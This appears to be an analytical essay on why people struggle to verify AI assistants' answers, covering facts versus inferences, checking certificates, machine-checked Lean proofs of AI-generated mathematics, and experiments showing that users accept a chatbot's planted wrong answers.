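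The method may make the citations look worse than they are. After the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements, an AI model judged whether each page supported the claim. It counted a claim as unsupported if the page left the matter uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the page may not have been meant to support.

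Other evaluations give different figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), one earlier benchmark found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's research tool and 94% for Claude with search, while the best system in another scored 65% for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations were accurate in three AI search engines. The tests used different questions and standards, and the companies have since released newer models, so no single rate applies to the next citation a reader sees. Even going by the more favourable results, a link is weak evidence that the page contains the claim beside it.

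A claim may be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. A reader who doesn't find the claim there has to look for another source to find out whether it is true, so checking takes longer than following one link.

Medical answers can also give people a lot to read. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. Of these, 327 cited no source, and the rest cited 8.5 sources on average. Someone who wants to know the maximum dose of ibuprofen would do better to read the leaflet in the box than these sources.

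### Facts that are costly to confirm

Yazan and colleagues chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, and these show that a simple fact can take a lot of work to confirm. One question was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. The right answer was "none", but the chatbot answered "BlackRock". A single page could have confirmed such a fund if it existed, but it couldn't show that no firm had committed one, so a careful participant had to look through similar investments, made in other years or for other amounts, and decide when to stop.

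Records can also disagree or go out of date. Recent counts give Colombia more plant species than Venezuela, but a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela higher. Suriname had the most forest per person of any country when the experiment took place, and Guyana overtook it soon afterwards.

Other facts have to be interpreted as well as found. Participants had to say when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, but Yazan and colleagues counted France's recognition in 2009 as the first, because Estonia had not called access a basic human right. To confirm the 2009 date, a participant had to interpret legal language, which is much closer to checking an inference than to comparing two numbers.

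Private facts may have no public record. A tenant with a note that the landlord promised to replace the boiler can ask the landlord, who may remember it differently or have a reason to deny it. Obscure facts, such as a village museum's opening hours in 1987, may survive only in an archive. Models probably guess more on obscure questions, because their training text contains less about them. If so, wrong answers will be most common where users would find it hardest to look up the right ones.

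### When a cheap check is worth making

By contrast, people could confirm most everyday facts in a minute or so. If 95% of an aid's answers are right and each check takes a minute, a user who checks everything spends about 20 minutes for each error found. That is reasonable for drug doses but a waste of time for the running times of films. Chapekis and colleagues did not record which summaries were wrong or what people did with them, so the low rate of clicking they found doesn't show overreliance.

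Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study had less excuse for not checking. The chatbot was wrong half of the time, so a check would have exposed an error much more often, if the participant found the right answer. Participants who didn't check had little sign of which answers needed it, and those who checked put as much effort into correct answers as into wrong ones.

People can therefore detect very few factual errors even when the facts are easy to confirm. If people opened the cited sources for 1% of wrong answers, and the sources always exposed the error, they would catch one wrong answer in 100 this way. Better sources would raise that figure only if people opened them more often.

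The studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed don't show whether people check facts more often than advice. Few measured checking directly, and none varied the type of content to see whether people examine some types more closely. For example, none tested whether users are more likely to check a number than medical guidance from the same chatbot.

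## What makes a conclusion cheap or costly to check?

A person can check a date by looking for a record of it. A recommendation usually has no record, so the person may have to work the problem out and see whether they reach the same answer. If they used an aid because they lacked the skill to do that, they can't check its answer this way either. This argument fits the ibuprofen case well, but most conclusions depend on several things, some of which are much easier to check than others. A person may therefore be able to check part of a conclusion even if they can't check all of it.

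### Where an inference can go wrong

Suppose the person with asthma and mild kidney disease gets this answer: "The limit is 1,200 mg a day. Short courses at low doses rarely harm people with mild kidney disease, and most people with asthma can take ibuprofen. Two tablets today should be fine." The answer could be wrong in four ways:

- One of its premises, the statements it starts from, is false.
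- A step from the premises to the conclusion doesn't follow.
- It omits a consideration that would have changed the conclusion.
- It doesn't fit the question, because it answers a slightly different one.

The person can look up the premises. The leaflet gives the limit, a hospital letter may describe the kidney disease as mild, and medical studies report how often short courses cause harm. Finding and reading the studies takes longer than reading the leaflet, but someone has recorded the results.

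The aid uses what happens to most people with mild kidney disease and to most people with asthma to predict what will happen to one person who has both. Nobody has recorded this inference, and it works only if the two conditions don't make each other worse and this person resembles the people in the studies. A reader needs some medical knowledge even to see that the answer assumes these things.

Omissions are even harder to check. Suppose the person also takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water and salt. Diuretics and ibuprofen together can strain the kidneys more than either does alone, but the answer doesn't mention diuretics. The person could confirm every sentence in it and still get bad advice. They can't confirm that nothing relevant was left out unless they know what is relevant. A printed list of medicines not to combine with ibuprofen, written by someone with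 that knowledge, would help, but only with the medicines it includes.

Users have an advantage in judging whether an answer fits their question, since they know what they wanted to find out. This person asked whether they should take the tablets, but the aid answered a narrower question, whether the tablets are likely to harm them. If paracetamol would relieve the headache at less risk, the answer could be true but still a poor guide to what to do. The person may notice that the answer omits alternatives, but only if they know a suitable one exists.

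Looking things up can therefore catch only some errors. Suppose 30 out of 100 wrong recommendations contain a false premise, and the other 70 have true premises but fail in some other way. A user who correctly checks every premise will detect 30% of the wrong recommendations. These numbers are only an illustration, but whatever the true share is, a user who can check only premises can't exceed it by working harder.

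### Having to know what doctors know

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who believes something because an expert does. The layperson has not done the research behind the belief and may lack the training or talent to do it. They may be unable to judge the expert's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig believed that relativity was correct, but he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported the theory.

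These handicaps vary in degree. When a service station attendant checked the oil and said it was fine, Hardwig believed him without thinking of him as an expert, because the inquiry was so simple. A patient who suspects their doctor is incompetent is much worse off. The patient may be able to expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but to settle the matter they "would have to know what doctors know".

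Hardwig also considers objections from laypeople. The patient with the diuretic might ask, "Doesn't it matter that I take water tablets?" Hardwig accepts that such an objection can be devastating, but argues that only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is. Checking for omissions therefore involves both thinking of the missing consideration and working out how much it matters. A layperson may think of it by luck or persistence and still be unable to judge the answer they get.

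Experts are in the same position outside their own specialities. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined about 2.5 million pictures to find 47 of the events they were looking for. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper, and none could have repeated the whole experiment.

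Hardwig does not find this alarming, because a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons, and deferring to an expert is then more rational than relying on one's own crude investigation. Someone who doubts an expert can ask other experts, but then they depend on those experts instead. They can also look for a motive to mislead, such as a financial interest, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Deferring still requires some grounds for thinking that the expert has done the necessary work. A patient may have such grounds for a doctor, who has passed examinations and answers to a regulator. The argument justifies deferring to an aid only if its user has comparable grounds.

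### Clothes, wine and engine repairs

Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example.

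An aid's answers also differ in how easily people can check them. A person can check a dose against the leaflet before taking the medicine. Someone who doesn't know the town can't check directions to the station in advance, but they will find out whether the directions were right by following them. Someone who takes ibuprofen on an aid's advice may never find out whether the advice was right, even if their headache goes away.

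Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain why buyers learn so little from results. If a car needs a small adjustment and the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs well afterwards. The owner can see that the problem has gone but not that a cheaper repair would have fixed it. Car owners are often advised to ask the mechanic for the old part. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, but only an owner who can recognise a worn part learns whether it needed replacing. Users who confirm that an aid's premises are true can be in the same position, because they may still not know whether its judgement is sound.

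Buyers who know as much as the seller may avoid this problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so their ability to recognize an unnecessary operation may not explain the whole gap.

Economists disagree about how well markets for credence goods prevent fraud. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model customers who can't assess what they need before or after buying it, and find that competition never eliminates fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers can have reason to be honest under certain conditions, such as when the customer can verify which treatment they received or the seller is liable if it fails. But many remedies in these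 markets work by removing a motive to cheat, as when the law stops doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. An aid can give bad advice without any such motive, so its user still has to find the mistake.

### Conclusions that are easier to check than to reach

Hardwig's argument and the credence-goods literature both concern cases where checking takes as much skill as solving. Plenty of conclusions aren't like that. Suppose a school wants to fit six exams into three days. Two exams clash if any student takes both, and clashing exams can't be on the same day. The school knows of eight clashes:

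- Art with Biology and with Chemistry
- Biology with Chemistry and with Drama
- Chemistry with Economics
- Drama with Economics and with French
- Economics with French

Mathematicians call this graph colouring. Each exam is a point, each colour is a day, and a line joins any two exams that clash. A timetable works if no line joins two points of the same colour. There are 3⁶, or 729, ways to assign six exams to three days, and most put clashing exams on the same day.

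An aid proposes Art and Economics on Monday, Biology and French on Tuesday, and Chemistry and Drama on Wednesday. The school checks this by looking for those three pairs in the list of clashes. None is there, so the timetable works. The check needs no skill at making timetables, and it stays manageable as the problem grows. Sixty exams can go into three days in about 4 × 10²⁸ ways, but a proposal with 20 exams a day has only 570 same-day pairs to look up.

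Now suppose the school asks whether two days would be enough. If the aid answers only "no", the school has nothing to check. If it answers "no, because Art, Biology and Chemistry all clash with one another", the school can confirm the three clashes in the list and see that each of these exams needs its own day. The three names are a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer without solving the problem again.

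Certificates exist for some quite difficult problems. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of proving that a large number is prime. This can take a great deal of computation, but the computer can also produce a certificate that someone else can verify quickly. Some methods for finding the cheapest or most efficient plan also produce a certificate that no better plan exists, so a phone might confirm a plan that a powerful machine found.

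Proving that something doesn't exist is usually harder. Suppose French clashes with all five other exams, and those five clash in a ring: Art with Biology, Biology with Chemistry, Chemistry with Drama, Drama with Economics, and Economics with Art. Three days are now too few, but no four exams all clash with one another, so the school has to follow an argument instead. French needs a day to itself, which leaves two days for the other five. Those days have to alternate around the ring, and because the number of exams is odd, the last falls on the same day as the first, with which it clashes. This argument is short, but nobody knows a form of certificate that stays short for every impossible timetable.

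To say that medical advice left out nothing relevant is also to claim that something doesn't exist. The question about the Indian investment fund was hard to check for the same reason. The timetable avoids this difficulty because the list of clashes is assumed to contain everything that matters. If the chemistry teacher is away on Wednesday, the school's check won't reveal the problem because the absence isn't on the list.

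### Someone has to do the work

Wei also gives examples of tasks that take as long to check as to solve, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as finding it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

A layperson can easily check some parts of a website but not others. Wei treats a site like Instagram as an easy case because it takes engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, which an owner who had paid for a secure website would also want to know.

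Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem. With enough test cases, a programmer can run a piece of code instead of reading it line by line. The skilled work happens earlier, when someone who can solve the problem writes the key or someone who knows how the code might fail chooses the tests. Similarly, a patient can check a drug combination against a list of interactions that experts have compiled. An answer key saves a lot of work when thousands of people use it, but there is no key for a question that only one person has ever asked.

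Wei proposes five conditions that make a task suitable for training AI:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A checker can verify a solution within seconds.
- A checker can verify many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, aids should become reliable soonest on the questions where users could most easily have caught the errors themselves. The remaining mistakes will tend to be in answers that are hard to check.

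Some fairly ordinary tasks have no quick check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation, where checking a paragraph more or less means translating it again. Readers who know only English can tell whether an English translation is fluent, but not whether it is faithful. The article treats using a second language model as the checker as circular when checking is almost as hard as solving. That seems too strong if the two models make different mistakes, since a disagreement would at least warn the user, although the user would still have to decide which model was right.

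### Recognising the right answer

Psychologists who study groups have asked whether members will accept a correct answer that one of them finds. Meikle (2022) describes task demonstrability as the criteria a task must meet for a group to choose the correct answer whenever any member prefers it. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions in 1986. The group must share a system of ideas for the problem, such as arithmetic. It must have enough information to solve the problem. Members who don't have the answer must know enough to recognise it when someone proposes it. The member who does have it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is right.

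The exam timetable meets all four conditions, because everyone understands what a clash is and has the list. Medical advice often fails the second, because sometimes nobody knows how a particular person's kidneys will react. It also tends to fail the third when the user is a patient. An aid can help a great deal with the fourth, because it can explain its answer for as long as the user likes and in whatever words they prefer. But the user may still not know enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

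Demonstrability therefore depends on who is in the group. Two pharmacists discussing the ibuprofen case may quickly agree that one of them is right, while a pharmacist and a patient can agree only if the patient defers. Meikle makes the related argument that the original concept suits modern work teams poorly because their members differ in expertise and their tasks have many parts.

### Is checking easier in general?

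Producing something with a certain property can be easy even when there is no general way to recognise that property. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Sudokus and timetables became standard examples because they are easy to check, so they are weak evidence that checking is normally easier than solving, or that medical advice is an exception.

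Users don't have to be able to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one they can't understand, can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. The same policy works with advice, but it makes users reject some right answers. Suppose an aid can put only 30% of its right answers into a form that a particular user can confirm. If the user accepts only answers they can confirm, almost everything they accept will be right, but they will reject 70% of the right answers. The patient with the ibuprofen might be able to fully confirm only one recommendation from the leaflet, which is to ask a pharmacist.

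Another reply is that errors are often easy to confirm once someone has found them. It may take an expert weeks to find a security hole in a program, but if they then use it to break in, anyone can see that it was there. A user could therefore ask a second expert or another aid to look for faults, and then judge only the reported ones. This would catch some errors the user could never have found alone. But each confirmed fault shows only that the program was unsafe before someone fixed it. When the reports stop, the user has to decide whether the program is sound or the search was poor, which again means relying on someone else's skill.

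Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it if a reasonable chance of catching an error is enough, but it may not if a single missed error could be disastrous. A scientist, for example, can review a paper much faster than it took to write, partly because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. Checks also become less effective when developers or customers use them to choose aids, because the wrong answers that remain will mostly be the ones those checks miss.

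### A test case from mathematics

In one respect, mathematical proofs should be easier to check than advice. If a conclusion such as Pythagoras's theorem follows from some premises, it still follows whatever else turns out to be true. A single fact about diuretics, by contrast, can overturn advice about ibuprofen. A proof may skip a case that it needed to cover, but a careful reader can find that gap by examining the proof. The reader therefore has to check only the premises, the steps and whether the conclusion fits the question.

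Checking the steps alone can be hard. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an AI model that it had not released. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript is 199 pages long. Few mathematicians know enough to referee any given manuscript, and a specialist can need far more than three hours to read one thoroughly.

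OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, and noted that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Although three is a small share of 722, the case shows that one error in reasoning can invalidate everything that depends on it, whereas a wrong phone number in an address book doesn't affect the other numbers.

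Spot checks are also much less useful for a long argument than for a list of facts. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a reader checks 100 steps and finds no mistake, that chance rises only to about 41%. If the reader instead checked 100 entries in an address book of 1,000 numbers and found no mistake, they would have good evidence that nearly all the entries were correct, which is usually all they need.

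A computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in a suitable language. Lean, the most popular among mathematicians, is both a programming language and a proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that around 45% of the OpenAI papers came with some Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew had none. A wrong sign in a formal proof would normally make some later step invalid, and Lean would reject the proof.

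A Lean proof is a certificate in the full sense, because the person relying on it doesn't have to follow the argument, or even be able to. In the 199-page manuscript, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal version of that claim is nine lines long and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A reader who trusts Lean only has to check those nine lines and the definition, not the difficult reasoning in the manuscript.

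These certificates are also becoming easier to produce. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. People who check their own papers also have an advantage over other readers, because they know what they were trying to prove.

### What the proof checker leaves to the reader

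Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the reader still has to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include zero. Lean accepts the resulting statement as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

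People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote the theorem for every n that is both at least 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement is automatically true. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed might think it had established Fermat's Last Theorem.

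Anyone competent in Lean could spot either mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose formal statement depended on more than 10,000 lines of code outside the standard library, which lacked the necessary definitions. A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

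In the OpenAI release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proposes a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Someone who saw that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

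Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written papers differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena reported in November that mathematicians still had not done this systematically, but saw no reason to expect the results to fail. The remaining check is far less work than refereeing 722 papers, and people who know both the subject and Lean can do it.

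Readers also rely on the checking software and on whoever ran it. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Most people will take someone else's word that a proof of that size passed, but that trust is much easier to justify than trust in a long argument, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

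Readers can have good evidence that a result is true without understanding why. OpenAI's model also found solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that break down after a finite time. Avigad and colleagues find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct, because of the Lean version. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere will need to understand them.

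Lean's success in mathematics gives only limited reason to expect similar success with advice. A program could confirm that a recommended dose is below the limit on a leaflet, that an aid has added up a tax bill correctly, or even that a recommendation follows from a list of medical rules. But someone would still have to decide whether the rules were right for this patient and whether the list was complete, which are the parts of the ibuprofen answer that the patient could not check.

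Both stored facts and inferences can therefore be easy or hard to check. The examples below assume a user with no special training. For a pharmacist, the ibuprofen question would belong in the easy column, and for a user who had lost the leaflet, the dose might belong in the hard one.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored fact** | The maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, with the leaflet in the box | A village museum's opening hours in 1987, which may survive only in an archive |
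| **Inference** | An exam timetable, with a list of the exams that clash | Whether a person with asthma and mild kidney disease should take ibuprofen |

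## Do people notice when an aid reasons wrongly?

Researchers can measure how often people catch an aid's bad conclusions by secretly making it produce some. They did this with calculators before trying it with chatbots. Calculators are a useful starting point because people rarely doubt them, even though a rough estimate is often enough to check their answers.

### Rigged calculators

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to some problems. In the first experiment, 120 students at a university in Louisiana used the rigged calculator and another 120 used a normal one. They worked on the same six problems, half of them as short stories and half as bare sums. The rigged calculator added 15% to two of the answers. It displayed 60 instead of 52 for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and $648 instead of about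 $564 for the price a student paid per credit hour when 12 hours cost $6,766.

LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they overrode the calculator with the right answer or typed the sum in again. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the grandmother's age did either, and only 8 of 109 did for the tuition fees. When the students could comment on the experiment at the end, four of the 120 mentioned any suspicion. Even these low rates may overstate how many students caught the error, because the calculator repeated its mistake whenever someone retyped the sum, and a student who then accepted it still counted as suspicious. False alarms were very rare, as fewer than 2% of students with the normal calculator retyped the sum for the age and nobody retyped the one for the fees.

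An error of 15% is easy to overlook, so LaCour and colleagues tried larger ones in pilot tests. Errors of 30%, 60% and 90% made little difference, and suspicion rose substantially only at 120%. In two further experiments with 242 students in Texas, the calculator therefore added 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old. It also gave the wrong sign for one multiplication and an impossibly large answer for another. In the last experiment, students who did well had a chance of winning a $5 gift card. The table shows the share of calculator users who became suspicious.

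| Problem | Small errors | Large errors | Large errors and a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| Price per credit hour | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, displayed as −63 | – | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9, displayed as 3.45 | – | 26% | 38% |

When the errors were large, students who read the problems as stories were more likely to become suspicious than those who saw only the sums, presumably because 114 is clearly an odd age for a grandmother but doesn't look absurd as the answer to "1,994 minus 1,942". The story about fees helped less, since few people know what a credit hour should cost. With 120% added, the calculator displayed about $1,240 per credit hour. At that price, 12 hours would cost almost $15,000, more than twice what the student in the story had paid. Students could have found the error with one multiplication, but most who used the calculator accepted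 its answer.

Students who were better at maths were more likely to become suspicious, although they used the calculator as often as everyone else. The prize seems to have made students try harder, since they did better on the separate maths tests, but it did not reliably make them more suspicious.

The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* defends the students on the grounds that little depended on their answers and people can't spend their time wondering whether to trust every tool they use. This seems right for calculators, which are almost never wrong unless someone has rigged them or pressed the wrong key. Automatically accepting a chatbot's answers is much harder to defend, because most users have presumably seen one make a mistake.

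### Following a chatbot's wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot. Their three experiments included 1,372 participants and 9,593 attempts at puzzles. The puzzles came from a reworded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

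In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, but its ability hardly mattered because hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Shaw and Nave summarise this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

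If overruling an answer counts as flagging it, people flagged about 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and about 7% of its correct ones. With half of the chatbot's answers wrong, checking at those rates raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 50% to only 54%.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their average confidence rating was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

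Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases where people keep thinking for themselves and use the tool to help, a narrower use of the term than Risko and Gilbert's. They counted every case of someone following a wrong answer as surrender, which goes further than the evidence because the data don't show what people were thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that comes to mind first, so some participants may have worked on the puzzle, reached the same answer and taken the chatbot's as confirmation. More than half of the answers people gave without a chatbot were also wrong, so the chatbot did not cause all of the mistakes in the 79.8%.

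The chatbot did cause some of the wrong answers, since access to it and the puzzles it got wrong were both assigned at random. The second experiment suggests that it harmed the people who used it. Without a time limit, people who opened the chatbot for at least two puzzles solved 20% of those it got wrong, while people who used it at most once solved about half of all their puzzles. People chose how much to use it, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

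### Could they have checked?

Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices. Many puzzles of this type have a similar check that takes a few seconds and only school arithmetic, so most people who followed the wrong answers seem not to have checked, although a few may have been unable to. These experiments are much weaker evidence about advice such as the ibuprofen recommendation, which a patient can't check by putting the answer back into the question.

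Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports this reading. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got no feedback and no payment for correct answers. Everyone also did one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
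| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overruled the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved puzzles that the chatbot got wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The groups differed only in the reward and feedback, so the rise from 42.4% to 64.2% means that many people without them could have solved puzzles they got wrong. The reward and feedback also made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People rejected fewer right answers, which would not have happened if they had only become more suspicious.

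People who could earn money by being right, and had just been shown the chatbot's mistakes, still followed most of its wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters because an employer can pay for accuracy, but nobody can tell a patient right after each piece of advice whether it was sound.

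People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time and corrected it 19.7% of the time. In the other 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer. When participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, they corrected 6.2% of the chatbot's errors and rejected another 13.8% without reaching the right answer. Some of them evidently sensed an error but had no time to identify it.

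### Wrong facts get the same treatment

People also accept plain factual errors from a chatbot, so they are not especially gullible about reasoning. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. A still from the film would settle most of these questions, and none requires reasoning. The researchers deliberately used an AI model that got nearly all of them wrong, although several stronger models answered most correctly.

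Participants could always decline to answer. In the first two of five experiments, people declined 36% and 44% of the time without the AI, but only 6% and 3% of the time when they could consult it. When people weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, so the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI.

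In that experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining a question neither earned nor lost money, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. Without the AI, people were right 33% of the time and declined 21% of the time, so they lost an average of about 1.3 cents per question. With it, they were right 17% of the time and declined only 2% of the time, and lost about 6.4 cents per question.

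Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI for fewer questions and gave more correct answers. Reminding them of the stakes before every question also made them decline to answer more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. The AI reduced how often people declined even when they had not asked for its advice. When its answer appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without the AI.

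Comparing these results with Shaw and Nave's can't show whether facts are easier or harder to check than puzzles, because the questions, the AI's error rates and the measures all differed, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked for another source. The film questions and the tampered word lists, which most people copied without objecting, show only that people can miss false facts very easily. To find out whether people miss faulty reasoning more easily, researchers have to test both kinds of error in the same experiment.

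### What is on the page and what is missing from it

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw a single picture with a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step explanation of why someone's behaviour in it was acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, Park and colleagues had planted one of three errors:

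- An omission, where the explanation skipped a necessary premise or step.
- A contradiction, where it denied something it had said earlier or drew a conclusion that its steps did not support.
- An invented detail, which appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

They then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and how much the person would trust the system to make similar judgements.

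| Explanation | Flagged as containing an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People caught contradictions, which are faults in reasoning, about as often as invented details, which are false facts. If faulty reasoning were harder to spot in general, people should have caught contradictions less often. How often they caught an error depended on whether it was on the page. Readers could find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the picture, but to find an omission they had to think of something that wasn't there.

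The patient whose aid did not mention diuretics faces this difficulty. People flagged explanations with an omission only about 24 percentage points more often than sound ones, compared with more than 50 points for the other two errors. Some of those flags probably came from the same vague suspicion that led 15.5% of people to object to sound explanations.

The moral scenarios make the figure for omissions hard to interpret. As Park and colleagues point out, readers may have thought that a missing step was too obvious to mention. If an explanation says that a man pushed into a queue and so behaved badly, hardly anyone needs to be told that pushing in is unfair. A reader who doesn't flag that omission may have supplied the missing step correctly, which a patient who doesn't know about diuretics can't do. Moral questions also have no agreed answer, so people may have judged the explanation by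 whether they liked its conclusion. Those who agreed more with the verdict tended to flag fewer errors, but the link was fairly weak, and noticing an error may have made people disagree.

The results for invented details have a different limit. The picture and the description were on the screen, so participants didn't have to search for anything. Many false statements in ordinary life take a search to expose, and people often don't search. The experiment also asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which probably made them look harder. It therefore compares how visible the errors are to people who are looking for them, and doesn't measure the effort of finding a source or whether people would decide to check at all.

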